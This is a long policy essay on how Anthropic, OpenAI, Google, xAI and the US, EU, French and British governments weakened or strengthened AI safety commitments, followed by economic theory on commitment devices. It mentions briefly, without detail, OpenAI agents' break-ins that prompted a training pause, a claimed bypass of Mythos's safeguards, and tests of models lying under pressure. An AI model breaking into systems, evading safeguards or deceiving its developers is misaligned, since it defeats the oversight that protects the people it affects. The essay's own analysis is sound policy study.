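Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of July 15, a week after this update. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The nonprofit evaluator METR read the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. At that rate, the gain in the example above would be about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's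 Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

On November 10, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The company said no current model had clearly met it, so it based the announcement on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

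Under version 2.2, crossing a comparable threshold required a stricter safety level, and Anthropic had to pause if it wasn't ready. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish reports on the results, but it doesn't have to pause. The declaration supports Karnofsky's argument about incentives, because Anthropic admitted crossing the threshold before the evidence forced it to. But the admission was easier to make because it had so few consequences.

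The new policy does require Anthropic to delay if it has developed or will soon develop a model beyond the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then wait until it can show that it has contained the catastrophic risks. This situation could now arise, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". On that view, Anthropic isn't far enough ahead for the clause to apply. Anthropic also decides what counts as clear evidence.

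Outside reviewers provide some check on these judgments. In October Anthropic gave METR extensive access to its data on how much AI was speeding up its research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the public still has to take METR's conclusions on trust.

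### Applying the lobbying test

A company that drops a promise because its rivals won't match it should ask for a law that makes everyone keep it. Anthropic accepted a version of this standard in 2024, when it paired an escape clause with a promise to lobby. It did badly by that standard in February 2026, when it dropped a promise not to train or release dangerous models but asked lawmakers only for transparency. It was also funding a group that supports AI safeguards, but GovAI thought Anthropic's efforts lagged behind what its own reasoning required.

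Anthropic did better from June, when Amodei's public requests became at least as demanding as the old promise, though the draft bill that leaked in October was much weaker. Anthropic therefore passes the test on its public statements, about four months late, but it is too early to judge the company on bills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company will publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which should make the test easier to apply.

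The record does not fit well with the theory that AI companies support regulation to burden their rivals. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture agenda" (Fortune, 2026). But a company that wanted the law to copy its own strict practices would have little reason to relax them first.

The power explanation is harder to rule out. Anthropic probably hadn't yet overtaken OpenAI in revenue in February 2026, but it may have loosened its promises because it expected to. It may equally have loosened them because it was still behind and stopping would have put it further behind.

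### OpenAI, Google and xAI

In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to release only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI simplified the risk levels and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before adjusting them, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

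| Policy | What rivals must do to change the company's safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Come close to causing a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Reach a dangerous capability, or come close, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Adopt strong safeguards themselves, in which case Anthropic matches them |

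OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 version in one respect, because it applies only if a rival has released the system. It also requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, but safeguards could still weaken gradually if each developer's were only slightly better than those of the worst.

In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk and moved it to its ordinary usage rules. More encouragingly, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent that July, it treated the product as highly capable in biology and chemistry and applied the matching safeguards, although it had no definite proof that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

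In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a military project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted both pledges in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and the senior Google executive James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. Google was already one of the world's most powerful companies in 2018, so a gain in power doesn't easily explain the timing. By 2025, the protest had faded and other AI companies had started working with the military.

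On the day it dropped the weapons pledge, Google DeepMind published a stricter version of its framework for catastrophic risks, with recommended security levels and a section on models that might deceive their developers. In September 2025 it revised the framework again, adding harmful manipulation as a risk and extending some safety reviews to models in large-scale internal use. Like Anthropic, it warned that security measures benefit society much less if only one developer adopts them. But when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it didn't publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later.

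xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline and finished in August, after it had released Grok 4. The final version set numerical limits, which are easier for outsiders to check than a promise to make a strong argument. One required a model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

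### How the promises scored

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible for them. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored about 52%, nearly three times the median. Companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

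These marks measure only the written frameworks, so a company could score well and ignore its framework, or score poorly and still behave carefully. The standard is also severe, since it comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers marked each framework only once, so the scores can't show whether companies were weakening their frameworks.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies made in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models before release and protecting the files that contain them. They wrote a detailed marking scheme for each promise and based the scores on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model files, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the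 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero may mean that a company kept its security arrangements secret, so the study probably understates compliance on that promise. OpenAI's top score is more informative because the study came out in August 2025, three months after Altman called prior approval "disastrous". OpenAI was keeping its existing promises better than its competitors while lobbying against compulsory rules. This is evidence against the simple theory that the company with the most users breaks its word first, though most of these promises are far less demanding than a pause.

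### Limits that held or tightened

The strictest limits that companies have actually followed came when they couldn't rule out a danger. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. These include filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI then, and the filters used some of its computing power and annoyed some legitimate users.

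In 2026 OpenAI paused model training after its agents' break-ins in July, and it held Astra back from wider internal use until the model passed its alignment evaluation. OpenAI did this even though it had lost its lead in revenue, which suggests that a company can slow down on its own when its models frighten or embarrass it enough.

Anthropic followed in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. The company also delayed full internal use of one model, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no safety incident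 caused the delay.

These steps fit poorly with the argument behind version 3.0 that a company pausing alone may make the world less safe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic saying earlier in the year that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) took the share filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. A month later Anthropic was slowing down by itself, although a delay of weeks is much easier to sustain than an open-ended pause.

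The November steps also count against the power view, because by then Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue. They fit the competition view better, in which a leader can be more cautious as its position improves. But Anthropic's lead may have had little to do with the steps. METR had just reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, and Democrats, many of whom had campaigned on AI, had just won Congress.

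Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long. He called Anthropic's 14-day wait experimental and said it might get longer. Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, still listed version 3.4 from July as the current text, so the company could drop the waiting period without amending its policy.

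## How governments changed their own AI rules

A company's safety framework binds only that company, but a government decides both what AI developers must do and how far outsiders can check the government's own use of AI. It can tighten one while loosening the other. Between June 2 and June 12, 2026, the Trump administration signed an order disclaiming any power to license AI models, replaced the rules on its own military use of AI, and made Anthropic pull two models off the market.

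### What Trump repealed and what he kept

Biden set his main rules for AI companies in *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023). The order required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. It did not give the government power to block a release.

Biden also limited the government's own use of AI. In March 2024 the White House budget office told civilian agencies to test AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using systems that fell short. That October a memorandum, NSM-25, and its accompanying guidance covered the military and intelligence agencies and banned some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Agencies monitored their own compliance, and the rules gave nobody outside the government a right to enforce them.

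Trump campaigned on repealing Biden's executive order on AI and revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy (text at Counsel Stack).

In April 2025 Trump's budget office rewrote Biden's AI guidance for civilian agencies but kept much of it, including tests before use and impact assessments for "high-impact" systems. Trump freed companies from limits immediately but kept many of the limits on his own civilian agencies. The power explanation predicts roughly the opposite, that a new incumbent would loosen the limits on itself first.

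### The May 2026 draft was already voluntary

The administration began to reconsider its hands-off approach after Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, in April 2026. By early May, White House officials were considering an order that would set up a working group on oversight, with a formal government review among the options, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them.

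Trump was due to sign an order on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some technology executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had telephoned the president with the industry's worry that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

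News reports gave different impressions of how strict the draft was. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* said it had "stricter requirements" than the order Trump eventually signed, and a source credited Sacks with keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. But Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the whole draft, which told agencies to design a "voluntary framework". The draft also stated that nothing in the section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order Trump signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains the same clause word for word.

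The only important difference between the two versions is that the government's maximum early access fell from 90 days to 30. In both, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers. Developers may then share those models with the government and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who also get them early. The draft that Trump refused to sign was not compulsory, though Sacks may have blocked a compulsory version earlier in the negotiations.

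Both texts count the days back from the release to other trusted partners, not from the public launch. A limited group could therefore have a model for well over 30 days before the public got it.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but acknowledged its drawbacks. Developers that took part would release models later than those that didn't, and companies had recently released six models in three months, which might be more than government testers could handle. A secret test would also let officials favour some companies when granting early access. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted these drawbacks because they thought the alternative was the White House improvising in a crisis, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

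The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), considered the signed order the administration's biggest step towards federal oversight of AI. It also noted that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) report in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that the White House denied it was overseeing models and called such oversight overreach.

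### Control by letter

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei. He barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own staff, from using the company's Mythos 5 and its consumer version, Fable 5. Anthropic decided the only way to be sure of complying was to switch both models off for everyone.

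The June order gave the government no way to stop a release, according to the Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), so officials used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told the newspaper that these laws were "very poorly suited" to the purpose because they cut off allied governments just when those governments needed the models for cyber defence.

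The two sides gave very different accounts of the reasons. An official told Axios that another company had claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Albergotti (2026) also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Sacks said Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*.

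Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the demonstration the company had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company also complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether the government was right.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Amodei had asked for mandatory outside testing only two days before the letter. Anthropic still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear". Anthropic had taken this position before it had anything to lose by it, though the loss of its product from the market gave it an obvious reason to repeat it.

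On June 26 the government let about 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach volatile and bad for both security and investors.

OpenAI faced milder restrictions. At the government's request, it limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 models to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026), each of which needed government approval before getting access (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models publicly on July 9.

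When reporters described this as a green light, a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a scheme is voluntary "in name only" when the administration punishes companies that refuse its requests. That seems right about Anthropic, but the threat can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, starting well before Lutnick's letter.

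### Whether ad hoc control is worse than rules

OpenAI called the restrictions temporary and said it didn't want government-controlled access to become the norm, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The company also complained that companies and officials were working without the standards that Trump's order had promised. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a flaw as narrow as Fable's, that would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Fortune (2026) reported that industry insiders and policy experts reacted to the Anthropic directive with disbelief.

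Fable was off the market for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was in restricted release for 13, both shorter than the 30 days of early access in the June order and far shorter than the 90 in the draft. The bigger problem was that nobody could know in advance what would trigger a restriction or end it. The Anthropic ban also came after the launch, so hundreds of millions of people lost a model they already had, which a review before release would have avoided.

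The industry's complaint carries less weight because the industry helped create the situation. Sacks was passing on the fears of some AI companies when he talked Trump out of the May order, and the version that followed gave officials no agreed way to deal with a dangerous model. But the companies harmed by the result weren't necessarily the ones that had raised those fears, and Anthropic had been asking for a law.

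A law that let officials block a model first and justify it in court afterwards would be as fast as sending one letter. This weakens the defence that an administration should act case by case because a formal process would have been slower if the danger had been real.

### The stance in autumn 2026

Agencies had 60 days from June 2 to write the testing framework, and they met the deadline. Constantin (2026) reported on August 3 in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. As of September 10, the framework still hadn't been published (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

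Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, since a public list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models for those tasks. That reason doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret. The government could say who makes the final decision, for example, without revealing any test questions.

The White House accord with six AI companies, reached later in September, has no penalties. By that autumn, the administration was asking more of developers than at any time since 2025, but it still rejected licensing and kept the terms of its own scheme secret. Its strongest power over a release still came from an export law written for another purpose.

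### Who can say no to the government

The administration, however, sought looser limits on its own use of AI. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon had barred the military from using the company's models in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which Chatham House says it had never done to an American company before.

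On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which replaced Biden's NSM-25. The new memorandum directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, which they report to two White House advisers.

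The memorandum bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". But unlawful surveillance was already illegal, so that ban depends on who interprets the law. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, says the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should draw the line. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for obeying the limits, part of the policy will be in a classified annex, and nobody outside the government can sue to enforce it.

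In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the memorandum's drafters of paying lip service to civil liberties. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change on paper, since Biden's memorandum also relied on human commanders being responsible, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the new one. Both assessments can be right, because when officials police themselves, the same rules can work well or badly depending on who the officials are.

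The clearest loss of oversight is the removal of contract limits. Letting a supplier refuse certain uses gives an outsider some power to stop the government, even if nobody designed it as a check. There is a serious argument for removing that power, because an elected government shouldn't have to ask a company's permission to defend the country, and a remote off-switch could get soldiers killed. But that argument supports moving the decision to Congress, as Nguyen recommends, and the memorandum leaves it with the executive.

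The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the two June directives as signs of an administration struggling to find a clear policy. But together with the Anthropic letter, they let the government demand more from developers and left developers able to demand less from it.

### France before and after Mistral

The European Union wrote its AI rules into law, which makes changes of position slower and easier to see. The AI Act bases companies' duties on how risky their systems are and adds further duties for developers of general-purpose models.

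In May 2022, while chairing the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, France proposed that developers of general-purpose AI meet some of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In April 2023, former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris, and within months it was France's best hope of competing with OpenAI. That November, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the models underlying general-purpose AI, and asked for codes of conduct instead. After negotiators agreed on the Act in December, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce.

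Macron was president throughout, so this looks like a reversal. However, a country chairing the Council is supposed to seek a compromise, so the 2022 proposal may not have been what France wanted. The European Parliament had also asked for much tougher rules after ChatGPT came out, so France was not opposing quite what it had proposed.

France had gained Mistral, a company that the rules would burden, and this raised the cost of oversight (c in the earlier model), even though France hadn't gained power the way a party does by winning an election. Italy signed the same paper but had no company like Mistral, so a general fear of falling behind America probably mattered too. The three governments only partly succeeded. The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models but made them lighter for most open models, which suited Mistral because it released many of its models openly.

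### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal excluded only military uses. National governments, including France, pushed to add defence and national security. They had a legal argument as well as an interest in the exemption, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its members.

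The police also got exceptions in the EU's AI Act. It bans them from using live facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people, prevent an imminent attack or find suspects in serious crimes. They also record their high-risk systems in a part of the EU's database that the public can't see.

Outside security, however, European governments accepted more oversight of themselves than the American government did. The EU AI Act bans scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It treats much of the AI used in welfare, policing and migration as high-risk, and public bodies must assess how such systems affect people's rights before using them. These duties are law, so a new government can't cancel them as soon as it takes office.

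The EU has delayed the high-risk duties in its AI Act, which were due in August 2026. When companies asked for a pause in July 2025, the European Commission flatly refused. In November 2025, it proposed delaying the duties until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Commission explained that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, which was true, but it had already known that in July.

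Ursula von der Leyen, who had promised AI legislation when she became Commission president in 2019, was still in office, so the delay partly reversed a policy she had championed. Governments also gave themselves extra time, because the high-risk duties bind police forces, border agencies and welfare offices as well as companies, though most coverage treated the delay as a concession to business. Public authorities already had until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

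Europe's ability to check the most advanced models also depends on Washington. Chatham House reports that the EU negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, got it in early June 2026 and lost it days later because of Lutnick's directive.

### Britain's missing bill

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Leading companies agreed there to let governments test their models, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do the testing. Sunak said he wouldn't rush to regulate, and he didn't promise binding rules.

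Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new Labour government repeated the plan, more vaguely, in the King's Speech that July, but had still not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In February 2025 Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Three days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

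The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. Anthropic lists it among the bodies that tested Fable's safeguards before the 2026 launch, so it was still examining new American models more than a year after the name change. The lack of a law is the larger retreat, because without one a developer can stop cooperating at any time.

Labour's handling of AI regulation is the closest parallel in AI policy to its 1974 promise of a freedom of information law, which it didn't keep in that term. Labour promised AI rules in opposition and didn't follow through in office under the same leader. But it may have changed its mind for reasons other than holding power, since the government was also courting American investment and dealing with a new administration in Washington that disliked AI regulation.

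The British government has a public register where departments describe the algorithms that help them make decisions. Using it became compulsory for central departments in early 2024, though only as policy, not law, and with exemptions for national security. Departments then added no new entries for most of that year, under the Conservatives and then Labour, and started again only after newspapers noticed the gap.

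### How oversight can help the next government

Registers and logs of this kind may have a drawback that appears only after a change of government. As Peterson argues, checks that make automated decisions reviewable also make it predictable which decisions will pass review. AI answers vary, so officials have to add fixed thresholds, standard reasons and records before the decisions can survive a legal challenge.

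An honest government sets up this system to save money, and a successor who wants to escape democratic limits inherits it. If the successor breaks the rules openly, good records make that easier to catch. The successor's officials can instead submit version after version of a borderline decision until one passes, then apply those lessons in other agencies. A predictable review makes that easier. In an older bureaucracy, they would have to persuade many people to bend the rules, and any of those people might refuse or talk to a journalist.

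Let s be how standardised the review is, from 0 to 1, and x the share of decisions that go through it. F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit the system. If we ignore weaknesses that would exist without it, the chance that the successor escapes its limits is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−ηxs)

Suppose ηx is 0.5. With no standardisation, open abuse succeeds 60% of the time. Standardising the review halfway cuts this to 20%, but standardising it fully cuts it only to 10%, because the early steps stop the most blatant abuses. Total risk falls from 60% to 38% at the halfway point, then rises to 45% with full standardisation, even though open abuse keeps getting harder.

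Safeguards can prevent this. Peterson suggests limiting how many versions officials can submit, separating the people who review decisions from those who carry them out, and overturning bad decisions faster. If these safeguards cut ηx to 0.2, the same reforms lower the risk from 60% to 28% and then to 26%, so completing the reforms is worthwhile. Peterson also distinguishes records that outsiders can inspect, which always reduce the risk in the model, from uniform approval criteria, which increase it.

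The model isn't based on data, and the numbers here are only illustrations. It also assumes that the law keeps a large grey area no matter how precise the procedures become. If clearer rules shrink that grey area fast enough, Peterson's reversal disappears.

The model doesn't fit American experience well so far. Trump didn't need to learn to get around Biden's main rules for companies, because he could revoke them with a signature. The danger Peterson describes is greater where procedures are hard to repeal, as in the EU, so making oversight durable and making it hard to exploit are separate problems.

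Biden's government created CAISI, under an earlier name, to run voluntary safety tests. Trump's government kept it and put it to a new use. In 2026, CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while the government decided which companies could have access to the model.

### More control, less accountability

The table separates changes made by the same leaders from those that came with a new party.

| Change | Who made it | Rules on companies | Checks on the government's own use |
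|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | New party | Looser | Many civilian limits kept |
| United States, 2026 | Same president | Tighter, case by case | Suppliers' limits removed, military rules replaced |
| France, 2022–23 | Same president | From supporting some duties to opposing binding ones | National security exempt |
| European Union, 2025–26 | Same Commission president | Delayed | Delayed, national security exempt |
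| United Kingdom, 2024–25 | Same party and leader | Promised law not introduced | Register without legal force |

Only the United States government gained more control over AI with less accountability. Its officials gained real influence over which models people could use, and they exercised it through letters and requests, under a framework the public couldn't read. Governments in Europe and Britain mainly reduced oversight of companies or introduced it later than promised, and they didn't take new powers.

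The timing of the American change is evidence against the simple power explanation. Trump had held office for more than a year before his administration started restricting models, and it acted soon after Mythos showed what such models could do. This fits the view that new information changes positions, as does Trump's lack of an earlier record of wanting these controls. Rivalry with China worked against restrictions, and Trump gave it as his reason for dropping the May draft. The third view, that leaders want rules that burden rivals, fits poorly with the evidence because the toughest restriction fell on an American company.

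The power explanation fits the governments' own conduct better. The European and British exemptions for national security stayed in place while almost everything else changed, and Trump removed one of the few outside checks on American military AI. But these governments had mostly never championed outside checks on their security agencies, so they had little to reverse.

Sacks objected that a later government might make the May draft's voluntary review compulsory. This reasoning fits the insurance model, in which politicians fear what their successors will do with the powers they leave behind. But the result in 2026 gave a successor more discretion, since the next president will inherit the precedent of the Anthropic letter without any published rule on when to use it.

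## How a commitment can bind someone who later gains power

Trump revoked Biden's AI order with a signature, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by rewriting its own policy. Neither needed outside approval. A commitment device is an arrangement made now that penalizes or prevents breaking a promise later. Economists and political scientists have studied such devices since the 1950s, mostly in bargaining, public finance and constitutions.

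### Why an honest promise can fail

Governments offer patents so that people will invent things. Suppose a drug costs 30 to develop. If anyone may copy it, the public gains 100 and the inventor earns nothing. Under a patent, fewer people can afford the drug, so the total gain is 80, of which the inventor gets 50. Before the drug exists, the best policy is to promise a patent. The inventor expects a profit of 20 and develops the drug, and society gains 50 after development costs.

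Once the drug exists, the 30 is already spent. Cancelling the patent would now raise the total gain from 80 to 100, so even a government that cares only about the public has a reason to break its promise. Inventors can foresee this, so unless something makes the government keep its promise, they won't develop the drug and society gains nothing.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses patents as one example of time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan at the outset but stops being the best choice once other people have acted on it. The committee that awarded the two economists the Nobel Prize (2004) called this the paper's key insight. The policymakers in the paper break promises even though they are neither selfish nor short-sighted, because nothing makes them consider how people's expectations of their choices affected what those people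 did earlier.

An AI developer can be in the same position. While it trails its competitors, a promise to accept outside checks can win it staff, customers and lawmakers' goodwill. Once it leads, it already has most of these benefits, and keeping the promise mainly takes money and time. The insurance model explains reversals by a change in the odds of holding power. Time inconsistency adds another reason, that a promise can stop being worth keeping because it has already brought the benefits it was made to win.

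### Tying one's own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can gain by giving up options. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he describes a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he won't do it. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

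The commitment can fail if the seller offers the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, since the third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Schelling suggested betting with many people, so that buying them all out would cost too much, or with someone whose business depends on never renegotiating.

Promises need similar support. Schelling noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. This right is useful to a company because few people would lend it money or sign a contract with it if nobody could sue it.

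### Whether a society can bind itself

In Homer's story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The philosopher Spinoza compared him to kings who tell their judges to ignore royal orders that break the law, in a passage quoted in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, applied the comparison to modern democracies in his book *Ulysses and the Sirens*, but later decided that he had taken the comparison too seriously.

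In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster quotes a historian friend's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this extreme but probably closer to the truth than the story of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. In 1791, for example, France's new constitution barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The king had no say in that rule. Similarly, if 51% of a constitutional assembly protect property with a rule that takes 67% to undo, they are binding future majorities.

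Ulysses relied on his crew to keep him tied to the mast. Similarly, a person who fears wasting an inheritance can buy a certificate that the bank won't cash for a year. But Elster points out that a society has no outside party to enforce its commitments in this way, except international bodies with powers of enforcement. According to *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, scholars now widely accept that the Ulysses story explains little about democratic constitutions. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, examines the remaining puzzle of why powerful politicians would obey constitutional rules that obstruct them.

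Some institutions bind themselves. Elster gives the example of the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90, which created a court that could strike down parliament's own laws. A company can bind itself more easily than a government can, because there are already courts and regulators outside it that can enforce its commitments. A government mostly has to divide power among institutions that can resist one another.

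### Four parts of a working device

A commitment can bind a party that later gains power only if outsiders can see when it has been triggered, the party doesn't control the enforcer, breaking it has real consequences for the party, and amending it requires someone else's agreement.

Schelling recommended attaching threats to visible acts, even if this makes the rule somewhat arbitrary. It is easier, for example, to punish people for carrying weapons than for intending to use them. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the aid programme for post-war Europe, announced that it would give more money to countries with sound policies. But it hadn't decided how much each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have checked whether it had rewarded anyone. Vague limits also make it easier to avoid punishment that would hurt both sides, because the enforcer and the offender then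 share an interest in deciding that nobody crossed the line.

The enforcer has to be someone the bound party can't dismiss, overrule or buy out. The third party in Schelling's house example doesn't meet this requirement, because the seller could buy them out. However, Sánchez-Cuenca (1997) argues in *Institutional commitments and democracy* that giving an agent more autonomy makes a commitment more credible and also makes the agent more likely to use its power against whoever granted it.

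For a commitment to hold, the expected penalty for breaking it has to exceed the gain, and the enforcer has to be willing to impose that penalty. Suppose a company gains 40 by breaking a rule. If the penalty is 100 but the regulator imposes it only 30% of the time, the expected penalty is 30, so the company breaks the rule. If the penalty is 50 and the regulator imposes it 90% of the time, the expected penalty is 45, so the company obeys. Schelling made a similar point about foreign aid. Recipients may not believe a threat to end aid completely, but they will believe a threat to cut it slightly for each small misuse.

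If a commitment's amendment rule isn't protected, the bound party can remove the other parts. Norway lets one parliament propose a constitutional amendment and requires a later one to adopt it. Sweden requires two successive parliaments to pass an amendment. A government in either country therefore has to face an election before it can change the constitution. These protections are never complete. Sánchez-Cuenca notes that Article 79 of Germany's constitution protects certain articles from amendment but doesn't protect itself.

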